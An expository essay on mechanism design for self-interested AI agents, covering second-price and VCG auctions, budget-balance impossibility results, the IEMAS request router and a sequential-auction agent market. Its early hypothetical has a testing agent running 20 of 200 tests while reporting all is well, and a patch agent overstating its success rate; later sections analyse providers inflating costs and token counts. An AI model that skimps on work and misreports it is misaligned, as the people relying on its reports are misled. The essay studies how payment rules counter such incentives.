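# Incentive-compatible coordination among self-interested AI agents: auctions, coalitions and strategic play

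## What mechanism design asks of self-interested agents

Mechanism design is the part of economics concerned with writing rules for self-interested participants who know things the rule-maker does not. An auctioneer can use it to settle who pays what, and a city can use it to decide whether a bridge is worth its cost. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the field goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who defined a mechanism in 1960 and introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. A mechanism is incentive compatible when no participant gains by misreporting what it knows. Computer scientists took up the theory when networks began to connect different people's machines. People have recently begun applying it to AI agents, programs built on language models that plan, use tools and pass work to one another, often for competing owners.

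### A workflow with three owners

Suppose a retailer hires three agents to fix a fault in its billing software. One writes a patch, another tests it, and the third installs it and watches for problems. A task split into dependent steps like this is called a workflow. Each agent belongs to a different company, which keeps its agent's earnings after paying for computing time. The agents are self-interested in the economist's sense that each acts to raise its own payoff, or its owner's, rather than the group's total.

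A full round of tests costs the tester 4 dollars. It suspects that the next cheapest tester will ask for 8, so it quotes 7. If the guess is right, the retailer pays 3 dollars more than the work cost, which only transfers money from the retailer to the tester. But if a rival with a cost of 6 quotes 6, the rival gets the job, and the group spends 6 dollars on work it could have had for 4.

The patch writer can overstate its skill. Suppose it repairs 60% of faults of this kind but claims 95%, and so wins the job over a competitor that honestly reports 85% at the same price. If a working patch is worth 100 dollars, the false claim costs the retailer 25 dollars on average.

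The tester can also skimp by running only 20 of the 200 tests, reporting that all is well and saving 3 dollars. The retailer sees the same report either way, and a fault that appears three weeks later could have come from the patch, the testing or the installation. Economists call this moral hazard. Honest statements of cost and skill don't prevent it, so the payment has to depend on some result that effort influences. If thorough testing raises the chance of a trouble-free month from 70% to 90%, a bonus of 15 dollars for such a month just covers the 3 dollars of effort (0.2 × 15 = 3). A flat fee of any size gives the tester no reason to make that effort, because it receives the fee either way. The bonus is still an imprecise reward, since a tester that skimps collects it 70% of the time.

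Agents can have private information about their abilities, even though a few companies make the leading models and anyone can test them. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) give two reasons in *MarketBench*, a benchmark of how well agents forecast their own work. Even a public model's success on a particular task is hard to predict in advance, and an agent also includes tools, instructions and stored data that its operator supplies and the buyer cannot see. In *IEMAS*, a proposal for routing requests among independently owned agents, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise expect providers to misreport their capabilities or serve only the requests that suit them, unless they have an incentive not to.

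### Rules, reports and equilibria

In Hurwicz's formulation, a mechanism is a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The outcome is usually an allocation (who does which step, who gets the machine) together with payments. An agent's private information is information available to the agent but not to the mechanism, such as the agent's cost or chance of success.

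Most of the theory gives agents a simple attitude to money. If agent $i$ attaches the value $v_i(a)$ to allocation $a$ and pays $p_i$, it ends up with

$$u_i = v_i(a) - p_i .$$

Economists call an agent's preferences quasi-linear when its utility is its value for the outcome minus its payment. A cost counts as a negative value, and money received as a negative payment. Social welfare is the sum of all participants' values minus their costs, so payments among them cancel out. An efficient allocation maximizes social welfare.

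The best-known prediction of what agents will do under a given set of rules is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Suppose two agents split the proceeds of a job that is worth 4 dollars if both are careless. Care by either agent adds 4 dollars to the value and costs that agent 3. If both take care, social welfare is 4 + 8 − 6 = 6. But each agent receives only 2 of the 4 dollars its own care adds, which is less than the 3 it spends, so neither takes care and welfare stays at 4. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare of the worst equilibrium, which here is 6/4, or 1.5. Teams in which effort is hidden often have this problem, which is one reason it matters how a team divides its reward. A common proposal is the Shapley value, which pays each member its average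 contribution.

A Nash strategy is best only against the strategies that the other agents actually play. In the dissertation chapter *Classic Mechanism Design*, Parkes therefore considers Nash equilibrium of little use to a designer unless the agents know one another's preferences very well. A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents do. When truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, the mechanism is strategy-proof, and an agent can bid well without predicting how its rivals will behave. Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker property that makes honesty best on average, provided that the others are honest and everyone shares the same beliefs about how costs and values are distributed.

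Two more properties determine whether anyone would agree to run or join a mechanism. Individual rationality means that no agent does worse by taking part than by staying out. Budget balance means that the platform collects at least as much as it pays out, so it needs no subsidy. Some theorems use a stricter version, in which payments must sum to exactly zero, and the difference matters below.

### Why honest bidding is dominant in a second-price auction

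Suppose several agents want the same hour on a graphics processor. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* starts with two natural rules that fail. If the hour goes free to whoever reports the highest value, every agent will name an enormous figure. If the winner pays its own bid, an agent that values the hour at 10 dollars gains nothing by bidding 10, so it should bid just above its strongest rival's bid, which it does not know. William Vickrey's 1961 rule still gives the hour to the highest bidder but charges that bidder the second-highest bid.

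In this example, an agent's true value is 10 dollars. Of the rival bids, only the highest affects it. The table gives the agent's gain in dollars when it bids below, at and above its true value.

| Highest rival bid | Agent bids 5 | Agent bids 10 | Agent bids 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If the highest rival bid $r$ is below 10, an honest bid of 10 wins and gains 10 − $r$. Any other winning bid gains the same amount, because the winner pays $r$ whatever it bid, and a losing bid gains nothing. If $r$ is above 10, an honest bid loses and gains nothing, as does any other losing bid, while a winning bid makes the agent pay $r$ for something worth 10 to it. If $r$ is exactly 10, winning and losing both gain nothing. So no bid does better than 10 against any $r$, and the same argument works for any other true value.

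In a procurement auction, sellers compete for the buyer's job. When a retailer hires a tester this way, the testers quote their costs, and the one with the lowest quote wins and receives the second-lowest quote. If the next-lowest quote is 8, a tester whose cost is 4 receives 8 whether it quotes 4 or 7. Quoting 7 can't raise its payment, but would lose it the job if a rival quoted 6. The retailer pays more than the winner's cost but learns which tester has the lowest cost. The auction doesn't protect the retailer from a tester that skips the tests.

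### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) showed that the idea extends far beyond a single item. Under the VCG mechanism, agents report their values, the mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest reported welfare, and each participant pays the loss it causes the others. If $a^*$ is the chosen allocation, agent $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_a \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*) .$$

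The maximum is the total the others could have had without $i$, and the other sum is the total they get with $i$ present. With a single item, the winner pays the second-highest bid and the losers pay nothing.

After paying, agent $i$ is left with its own true value plus the other agents' reported values, minus a term it cannot influence. When $i$ reports truthfully, the mechanism maximises the sum of those values, so $i$ cannot gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy.

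An example with two processor hours shows how the rule works and where it is weak. Agent A needs both hours and values the pair at 10 dollars. B values a single hour at 6, and C values one at 7. B and C win because their combined value of 13 exceeds A's 10. Without B, A would take both hours and the others would get a total value of 10. With B present, they get only C's 7, so B pays the difference of 3. Likewise, C pays 4. The seller collects 7 dollars, although A was willing to pay 10. If B and C collude and each claims a value of 10, they still win and pay nothing. Strategy-proofness protects against agents that lie alone, but as Parkes notes, the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no efficient, strategy-proof mechanism can also be safe from coalitions.

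### What cannot be had together

In an auction, the seller receives the payments. If several companies must jointly choose a language model to run their shared workflow, there is no seller to receive the money that VCG collects. The companies cannot simply divide it among themselves, because each company's refund would then depend on its own report, and truthful reporting would no longer be its best strategy.

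Green and Laffont showed in the late 1970s that no mechanism can be strategy-proof, efficient and strictly budget balanced all at once when agents have quasi-linear preferences and may attach any values to the alternatives (Nath and Sandholm, 2016, *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*). Strict budget balance means that payments always sum to zero.

The proof for two agents is short. It uses a theorem that *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) credits to Green and Laffont and to Bengt Holmström: every efficient and strategy-proof mechanism in this setting has the form that Groves described. Each agent pays an amount that depends only on the other's report, minus the other's value for the chosen alternative. If the two payments always sum to zero, maximum welfare must equal one term that depends only on agent 1's values plus another that depends only on agent 2's.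 This is impossible when, for example, the agents are deciding whether to change models and each would either gain 2 or lose 2 from the change. Maximum welfare is 4 if both would gain, and 0 in the other three cases, where keeping the current model is at least as good. If maximum welfare were a sum of two separate terms, the cases "both gain" and "both lose" would add up to the same total as the two mixed cases, but the totals are 4 and 0, so the payments cannot always sum to zero.

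This theorem does not require individual rationality, although later papers sometimes include it. Liu and colleagues, for instance, cite Green and Laffont for a conflict among four properties, including individual rationality. Individual rationality does matter when budget balance means only that nobody has to pay a subsidy. VCG can meet this looser condition for joint decisions, but it may leave some agent worse off than if nothing had changed. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, studies joint decisions with a status quo, where agents may value each alternative to it at any positive or negative amount. In that setting, efficiency, individual rationality, strategy-proofness and freedom from subsidy are incompatible.

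Trade has a similar problem. If a buyer privately values a service at 10 and the seller's private cost is 4, VCG charges the buyer 4 and pays the seller 10, so someone else must cover the difference of 6. An ordinary auction with a passive seller avoids this problem because the second-price rule is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and needs no outside money.

A designer can achieve strict budget balance by giving up some efficiency. Nath and Sandholm prove that any deterministic mechanism that is strategy-proof, strictly budget-balanced and neutral between the alternatives must have a "sink" agent, whose values are ignored and who receives the money that the others pay. In the worst case, the welfare lost per agent shrinks in proportion to 1/$n$ as the number of agents $n$ grows, so the loss is modest in a large group but serious among three agents.

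Another option is to require only Bayesian incentive compatibility. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, built such mechanisms that are efficient and strictly balanced. These mechanisms require shared knowledge of how values are distributed, and an agent that already knows its own value may prefer to stay out. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite later proved that when a buyer and a seller bargain and trade is possible but not certain, no mechanism is efficient, balanced and individually rational (so that both are willing to take part), even under the Bayesian standard.

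Nakamura asks how much a designer must know to avoid paying a subsidy. Let $S$ be the surplus, the largest total gain over the status quo. The designer can avoid a subsidy if she knows some number $r$ such that a positive $S$ lies between $(n-1)r/n$ and $r$. She can then set the payments so that every agent gains $S$ minus a fixed charge of $(n-1)r/n$. Nobody loses if $S$ is at least as large as the charge, and the agents' gains add up to no more than $S$ if $S$ is at most $r$, so no subsidy is needed. With two agents and $r$ = 100, the designer only needs to know that the surplus lies between 50 and 100. With ten agents, the range narrows to between 90 and 100. Nakamura also shows that for payments to sum to exactly zero, the designer must know a positive surplus exactly.

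### Markets for software before language models

Engineers let programs bid for work long before language models existed. In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager program announces a task, contractors bid, and the manager awards the task to one of them, which does the work and reports back. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for outsourcing between language-model agents, lists the protocol's known faults, among them heavy message traffic in large systems and crude handling of failed tasks. A more basic problem is that the protocol specifies who sends which message and when, but has no payment rule that would make an honest bid the best one.

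Market-oriented programming introduced prices in 1993. Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* divided activities and resources among programs by computing the competitive equilibrium of an artificial economy, which is the set of prices at which supply meets demand when every participant takes prices as given. It tested the method on the problem of moving several goods through one network. A designer who writes all the programs can easily make them take prices as given, but an agent that has its own owner and trades enough to move a price has a reason to behave differently.

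Routing messages and scheduling tasks are standard computing problems with known algorithms. But when the machines have several owners, the algorithm depends on what the owners choose to report, so its design has to include payments. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen addressed this problem at the end of the 1990s in what they called algorithmic mechanism design.

### Willingness, knowledge and understanding

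The classical theory assumes that an agent knows its own values and picks its best strategy without error. A language model, however, has to read a description of the rules, estimate what the job will cost it, and write a bid. Good outcomes then depend on three separate conditions: the agent must be willing to bid truthfully, know its own costs, and understand that truthful bidding is in its interest.

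Payment rules address only whether agents are willing to be honest, and they work only for agents that have the goals the theory assumes. If an owner prompts an agent to win every job regardless of profit, the second-price rule gives it no reason to bid honestly.

Another difficulty is that an agent may not know its costs when it reports them. The cost of a job depends on how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) it takes, and the agent finds that out by doing the job. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models released in 2025 to forecast their own token use on 93 real software repairs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview typically expected to use about 1,800 tokens and used almost 56,000. An honest cost report can therefore be wrong by a factor of thirty, and VCG will then choose the best allocation for the reported costs, which may not be the best for the actual ones.

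*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested AI models' understanding of second-price auctions with three bidders and values of up to 49 dollars. All four models in the main test bid too low, by an average of 0.5 to 5.3 dollars. Every model's average shortfall shrank when the sealed bid was replaced by a rising price and the model only had to say at each step whether it would stay in. The rule for choosing the winner and setting the payment was the same in both formats. Explaining why honest bidding is safe also improved play, while prompting models to think about their opponents' beliefs made it worse overall. Zhu and colleagues chose older models that still made mistakes, and found that more capable ones already bid close to truthfully.

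The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two small Llama models in the same second-price auction, in which the eventual winner valued the item at 90. One model bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The other did so once, and its remaining bids fell between 75 and 100. The item still went to the right bidder every time because the nearest rival's value was well below these bids, so a platform that checked only who won would have missed the difference. In a closer contest, the inexact bids could have sent the item to the wrong agent.

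Two common standards, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and Agent2Agent for delegating work between agents, specify how messages travel and leave incentives to whoever builds on them. If agents report in plain text, something must still turn their sentences into bids, and that step can introduce another kind of error. Albayaydh and Zhao at first recorded their truthful model as less truthful than it was, because their software took the first number in its answer as the bid, although that number came from a list of reasoning steps. In a bargaining experiment with the other model, they read three negotiations that the software had marked as failures and found that two had ended in agreement.

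## Matching requests to model providers with VCG payments: the IEMAS router

A router decides which language model answers which request. Most routers belong to one company, which can see all of its own machines. IEMAS, which Liu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in March 2026, is a router for an open network where the models belong to independent providers. It matches requests to providers in batches and charges VCG payments to the clients, which may be agents passing on one step of a workflow. Liu and colleagues write that the design guarantees "truthful capability reporting", but their truthfulness theorem is about clients, not the providers whose capabilities are reported.

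### How the router makes a match

A trusted program called the proxy sits between clients and providers. It holds incoming requests for a few milliseconds to form a batch. For each request, it predicts how much each provider's answer would cost, how soon it would start to arrive and how good it would be.

A provider's cost and speed depend heavily on the text it has already processed. A model must process the whole prompt before it can answer, and it stores the intermediate results in a key-value cache. When the next prompt in a conversation begins with the same text, the provider can reuse those results, while any other provider would have to start over. The proxy can't inspect a provider's cache, so it records the last prompt it sent to each provider in each conversation and measures how much of the new prompt matches that record, starting from the first character. If the first 3,600 characters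 of a 4,000-character prompt match, the overlap score is 0.9.

The score goes into a predictor along with the prompt's length, the turn number and the provider's current load. Every provider has its own predictor, built from Hoeffding trees, which are decision trees that grow as new data arrive. After each answer, the proxy updates the predictor with the latency, cost and correctness it observed. In the experiments, the proxy checked correctness against the benchmark's answer key, but an open market would need another way to check it.

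The proxy turns the predicted quality $P$ and latency $L$ into the client's value for that provider, $v = \delta P - (1-\delta)L$, where $\delta$ is the weight the client puts on quality over speed. Subtracting the predicted cost gives the net value $w_{ij} = v_{ij} - c_{ij}$ of sending request $j$ to provider $i$. The proxy drops pairs with a negative net value and looks for the matching with the highest total net value that assigns each request to at most one provider and stays within each provider's capacity.

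This is a network flow problem. One unit of flow enters at each request, passes to a provider and leaves through an edge whose capacity is that provider's free capacity. Sending request $j$ to provider $i$ has cost $-w_{ij}$, so a flow with a lower total cost is a matching with a higher total value. A min-cost max-flow algorithm sends as many units as the network can carry, at the lowest total cost.

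With thousands of providers, solving a single large network would take too long, especially since calculating the payments requires solving it again without each request in turn. IEMAS therefore groups providers into hubs by model size, specialism and benchmark results. A fast classifier sends each request to a hub, which runs its own auction. In a simulation with 100 providers and 200 requests, using more hubs cut the solving time sharply and reduced welfare only slightly. The grouping has to suit both requests and providers. When Liu and colleagues sorted only one or the other by type, requests became concentrated on the few strong providers, and more clients ended up worse off than if they had not taken part.

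### Three requests and two providers

Suppose providers A and B can each take one request. Serving a request costs A 2 cents and B 1 cent. The table gives the clients' values in cents and the net values after subtracting those costs.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at A | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Value at B | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Net value at A | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Net value at B | 5 | 6 | 2 |

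The best matching sends request 1 to A and request 2 to B, for a total of 8 + 6 = 14. The next best swaps the two and totals 11. Request 3 goes unserved.

Let $W(C)$ be the highest total net value for the set $C$ of requests. A client whose request $j$ goes to provider $i$ pays

$$p_j = W(C \setminus \{j\}) - \big(W(C) - w_{ij}\big) + c_{ij}.$$

This is the provider's cost plus what the other clients lose because $j$ is there. Without request 1, the others could get at most 9, with request 3 at A and request 2 at B. With request 1 present, they get 14 − 8 = 6, so request 1 pays 9 − 6 + 2 = 5. Without request 2, the others could get at most 10, and with it they get 8, so request 2 pays 10 − 8 + 1 = 3.

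Request 1's owner pays 5 for an answer worth 10, and the gain of 5 equals what the request adds to the total (14 − 9). The same is true for every honest client, and by the usual VCG argument no client can do better by lying. For example, if request 3's owner falsely claims that an answer from A is worth 11, the router assigns A to request 3 instead of request 1, and request 3's owner pays 10 for an answer worth 5.

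Honest clients never lose by taking part, because an extra request cannot lower the best total. The payments also cover the providers' costs. In this example, the payments are 8 cents and the costs are 3 cents. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hub could keep the difference or share it among the providers.

### When a provider overstates its cost

Suppose the proxy pays each provider the cost it reports, and B claims a cost of 4. B's net values fall to 2, 3 and −1. The best choice is still to send request 1 to A and request 2 to B, for a total of 11, so B keeps the job. B receives 4 for work that costs it 1, a gain of 3, whereas it would have gained nothing by reporting honestly. Of that gain, 1 cent comes from the charge for request 2, which rises from 3 to 4, and the other 2 cents come from the hub's surplus. B could safely have claimed any cost below 7. Above that, the proxy would leave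 request 2 unserved, and the true total would drop from 14 to 8.

The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that providers' costs are honest. Liu and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the proxy measures costs itself. It multiplies the numbers of new prompt tokens, cached prompt tokens and output tokens by a price for each kind. But this calculates what the provider charges, which can differ from what the work costs the provider. If a provider charges 4 cents for work that costs it 1 cent, the proxy records the cost as 4 cents.

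The token counts also come from the provider. If a provider reports that it found nothing in its cache, the proxy charges the whole prompt at the uncached rate and deletes its own record of the overlap. An inflated bill raises the predictor's cost estimate for next time, which might lose the provider some work later, but in the example B had a margin of 6 cents before it lost anything.

Overcounting can be hard to spot because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens while the provider reports four, and the user sees the same word either way. They prove that a pricing rule removes the incentive to overcount only if the price of each token is proportional to its number of characters. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*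 (2025) instead proposes a trusted auditor who sees how the model generated its text and runs a statistical test for misreported tokens. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, check bills against receipts that providers have authenticated, which adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. These methods can establish how many tokens a client should pay for, but not what a token costs the provider to produce.

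Liu and colleagues mention that IEMAS could make "symmetric payments" to providers when needed. In the example, B would receive its cost plus what it adds to the total, which is 1 + (14 − 8) = 7. B would then have no reason to lie, since 7 is the highest cost it could have claimed and still been matched. The same rule would pay A 2 + (14 − 6) = 10. But the clients pay only 8 between them, so the hub would have to cover the other 9. VCG usually has this problem when both sides of a trade have private information, and Liu and colleagues avoid it in IEMAS only by assuming that one side has no private information.

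*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) describes a platform that puts providers' incentives first, for repetitive work with answers that software can grade. The platform uses the grades to learn which providers are good enough. Among those, it mostly picks the lowest bidder and sets the payment from the next-lowest bid, with an adjustment for how often it has tried each provider. A provider that knows neither its rivals nor how much work is coming maximizes its worst-case estimated profit by bidding its best estimate of its own average cost. In a simulation of 70,000 queries, the cheapest qualified provider ended up with at least 96% of the work. By the end, buyers paid 10% less than the listed price on science questions, where two providers had similar costs, and 51% more on school mathematics, where the cheapest provider had no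 close rival. The researchers programmed the simulated providers to bid honestly and set their costs at list prices minus an assumed margin.

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which each provider reports its cost and its chance of producing an acceptable answer. The buyer calculates the expected surplus from each report and chooses the provider with the highest. The winner receives the value of the task if its answer passes the buyer's check and nothing if it fails, minus the runner-up's surplus in both cases. For a task worth 10, a provider with an 80% chance of success and a cost of 2 has an honest surplus of 6 (0.8 × 10 − 2). If it claims certain success, it can also beat a rival with a surplus of 7, but then it loses 1 on average (8 − 7 − 2). However, only the reported surplus affects the result,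 so the provider could equally claim a 90% chance and a cost of 3. The buyer therefore learns which provider offers the best deal, but not necessarily how capable that provider is.

When IEMAS matches requests, its proxy infers providers' quality from their past answers, not from their claims about their capabilities. A false claim therefore has no obvious way to affect the matching, except perhaps when the operator sorts providers into hubs. The published algorithm also computes clients' values from the predictions instead of collecting them from clients. The truthfulness theorem, however, applies to a version of IEMAS in which clients submit bids, as they do in the paper's general model.

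### Why the solver has to be exact

VCG payments make honesty optimal only if the proxy finds the best matching. Suppose it instead takes a shortcut and repeatedly picks the remaining compatible pair with the highest net value. Request 1 is worth 10 at A and 9 at B, request 2 is worth 8 at A and 1 at B, and costs are zero. The shortcut sends request 1 to A and request 2 to B, for a total of 11, although the reverse would give 17. Request 1 pays 7, because without it request 2 would have had A and gained 7 more, so its owner is left with 3. If the owner had instead reported a value of 0 at A, request 1 would have gone to B and paid nothing, leaving the owner with 9.

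If the owner claims that A is worth only 7, the shortcut first assigns request 1 to B and then request 2 to A. Request 1 now imposes no loss on other requests, so its owner pays nothing and gains 9. The owner benefits from lying because the lie corrects the shortcut's mistake. An exact solver would have found the same matching from honest reports.

This problem is general. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) proves that in combinatorial auctions, where bidders want bundles of items, no reasonable mechanism with VCG payments is truthful unless it computes the optimal allocation. Roughly speaking, a designer can only limit the set of outcomes in advance and then find the exact best one within it. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) does this for users who bid for a place in a provider's queue. It considers only schedules that keep prompts with the same beginning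 together, which protects the cache, and shows that this restriction never loses more than half of the possible welfare.

Matching is easier to solve than a combinatorial auction because fast exact methods exist for it. Liu and colleagues show that the flow algorithm never gains by splitting a request between providers, so its answer is a valid matching. But a maximum flow has to serve as many requests as it can, even when serving fewer would produce more welfare, so their conclusion that the algorithm always maximizes welfare doesn't quite follow.

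The gap appears in the earlier example when B claims a cost of 4. To calculate request 2's payment, the proxy needs the best total for requests 1 and 3. It has dropped the pair of request 3 and B because that pair has a negative net value. The best total is 8, from sending request 1 to A and leaving request 3 unserved. But a maximum flow has to serve both requests, so it sends request 1 to B and request 3 to A, for a total of 5. Request 2 would then pay 1 cent, although the hub owes B 4. A simple fix is to give the network an option to leave a request unserved at no cost.

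The theorem also doesn't cover how requests are assigned to hubs or how bids in one batch affect later ones. The classifier chooses a hub partly from the quality of service that a request calls for, so a client that can influence this choice may gain by misdescribing its needs and landing in a less crowded hub. The theorem treats each batch separately, but a conversation runs over many batches, and the provider that answers the first question will have the cached context for the second. A client might therefore bid more than the first answer is worth to it to secure the provider it wants for the rest. Harris and colleagues point out a similar limit in their auction. Honest bidding is optimal within a batch, but a user with a fixed budget may have to save money for later batches.

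### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues ran three small open models from the Llama and Qwen families on ordinary graphics cards, with memory limited so that the caches would often overflow. They compared IEMAS with four learned routers (GraphRouter, GMTRouter, MFRouter and RouterDC) and with random assignment. The tests were CoQA (conversations with follow-up questions), QuAC (longer contexts) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The table compares IEMAS with the best competing result on each measure. Latency is the time until the first token arrives, and cost is in the paper's own units.

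| Test | Measure | IEMAS | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Cache hits | 80.2% | 53.1% (GMTRouter) |
| CoQA | Cost | 6.9 | 9.5 (RouterDC) |
| CoQA | Latency | 355 ms | 342 ms (GMTRouter) |
| QuAC | Cache hits | 63.6% | 48.8% (MFRouter) |
| QuAC | Cost | 15.9 | 15.4 (MFRouter) |
| QuAC | Latency | 162 ms | 189 ms (random) |
| HotpotQA | Cache hits | 8.9% | 5.4% (MFRouter) |
| HotpotQA | Cost | 28.7 | 34.2 (RouterDC) |
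| HotpotQA | Latency | 284 ms | 372 ms (GMTRouter) |

IEMAS reused far more context in the conversations than the other routers did, and it came first on seven of the nine measures. Its headline gains are smaller against stronger baselines. Liu and colleagues report a 35% cut in cost, which comes from comparing IEMAS with MFRouter on CoQA. RouterDC was cheaper than MFRouter there, and against it the saving is 27%. The reported speedup of 2.9 times matches the gap between IEMAS and the slowest router on QuAC. Against the fastest, random assignment, the speedup is about 1.2 times.

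When everyone reports honestly, the proxy picks the same matching whatever it charges, so any improvement comes from predicting cache reuse and assigning requests jointly. These results are therefore not evidence about the payments. The comparison didn't include a router that tracked the cache in the same way but charged fixed prices, which would have separated the effect of the payments from that of the routing.

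A separate simulation tested incentives over 100 auction rounds with four scripted bidders. One always bid its true value, one consistently bid high, one consistently bid low, and one bid randomly around its true value. The honest bidder's profit grew steadily, and the others did worse. This is consistent with the theorem for clients, but it is weak evidence because the theorem covers every possible false bid and the simulation tried only three fixed strategies. The simulation also doesn't show how a language model would bid if it knew the rules and could choose its own bids.

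### Preferences that depend on the prompt

Another objection would apply to any VCG mechanism for language models, however good its solver, because a model's preferences may change with its prompt. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) derives a theorem that with two or more such agents, honest reporting is not a dominant strategy under VCG for some assignment of prompts.

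The proof considers an agent that prefers outcome $a$ under its current prompt and outcome $a'$ under another. The agent then lies by reporting the values it would have had under the other prompt. These numbers meet the proof's conditions:

| | Value of $a$ | Value of $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, current prompt | 10 | 6 |
| The agent, other prompt | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else together | 8 | 3 |

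An honest report leads to $a$, with a total of 18 against 9. The false report leads to $a'$, with an apparent total of 13 against 9. In the thesis, the agent's payment is what the others get with it present minus what they would get without it. If the agent reports honestly, it pays 8 − 8 = 0 and ends up with 10. If it lies, its payment is 3 − 8 = −5, so it receives 5 on top of an outcome worth 6 to it and ends up with 11, which seems to make lying the better choice.

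But the payment has the wrong sign. VCG charges an agent what the others would get without it minus what they get with it. Under this rule, the liar pays 5 for an outcome worth 6 and is left with 1, while an honest report still gives it 10. Changing the numbers wouldn't make lying profitable, because lying could benefit the agent only if $a'$ had a higher true total than $a$, and the mechanism would then have chosen $a'$ from an honest report.

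The proof doesn't really depend on prompts either. Guo treats the agent's values under its current prompt as its true values, and uses the other prompt only as a source of false reports. The VCG theorem already covers every false report, whatever its source.

The VCG theorem assumes that each participant has one fixed valuation. A language model may not have one, but its owner often does. Suppose an answer is worth 10 cents to a retailer, whose agent bids 6 cents when told to be frugal and 12 when told to be quick. Writing the prompt is then part of bidding, and the retailer's dominant strategy is still to bid truthfully, by choosing a prompt that makes the agent bid 10 cents. If the agent represents no owner's interests and its values change between the bid and the answer, no bid is the true one, and the theorem doesn't apply.

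Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as a remedy. At every decision in such a mechanism, the worst result of acting honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating. A rising-price auction for a single item is one example, and such rules may well be easier for a model to follow. But every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is also strategy-proof in the ordinary sense, so it needs a fixed valuation just as much as VCG does. Guo's numerical guarantee for these mechanisms assumes that prompts change the agent's values only slightly. If that is true, an honest bid under VCG is also close to optimal.

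## Passing a task along a chain of auctions: Google DeepMind's agent market

IEMAS sells one answer at a time, but in a workflow, an early step often has no value of its own. A file of well-chosen documents earns nothing until another agent turns it into an answer, and someone must then decide how much of the reward should go to the agent that found the documents. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, uses resale prices to set that share. An agent buys the unfinished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent, and the agent that finishes it collects the customer's reward.

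### Buying, improving and reselling a task

What the agents trade is the state of the task, which is the text that has accumulated so far: the question, the documents, perhaps a draft. At each step, the agents that can do something with the state bid for it. The highest bidder pays the agent that is selling, runs its own language model on the text, and puts the new state up for auction. Its profit is

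$$U = P_{\text{in}} - P_{\text{out}} - c ,$$

where $P_{\text{out}}$ is the price it paid for the state, $c$ is the cost of running the model, and $P_{\text{in}}$ is the price at which it resells. For the last agent, the customer's reward takes the place of $P_{\text{in}}$.

Suppose a customer offers 100 cents for the answer to a research question. A writer that can turn a file of documents into an answer for 20 cents values the file at 80. If it pays 70 for the file, a researcher that can find the documents for 10 cents values the question at 60. These prices pass the reward back along the chain, so nobody has to plan the sequence or judge each agent's contribution, and an agent that adds nothing useful can't resell at a profit.

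### From the bucket brigade to cloned bidders

The idea dates from *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985), which used it in programs made of many simple if-then rules to decide which early rules deserved credit for a later success. Each rule has a strength and bids a fraction of it whenever the rule's condition holds. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, and collects payments from the rules it triggers. Holland compared each rule to a middleman, who survives only by selling for at least as much as he pays.

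The reward enters at the end of the sequence, so the first success strengthens only the last rule. That rule then bids more, which strengthens the rule before it on the next run. A reward therefore takes about $n$ runs to reach a rule $n$ steps back. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) added entry and bankruptcy, so new agents could join the market and poor ones dropped out. In this market, the price of acting came to estimate the future reward.

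Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt this kind of market with language models. A new agent's bid is set slightly above its rivals' bids at the first auction it can enter, which guarantees it one trial. The bid never changes afterwards. Agents that run out of money disappear, and rich ones produce variants of their own prompts. On competition mathematics, the best run of a population of Llama agents limited to short outputs reached 57.0%, against a published 51.9% for the same model without those limits, but the mean across runs was 43.9%. Since the agents can't adjust their bids, the experiment tests selection and gives little evidence about how self-interested bidders would behave.

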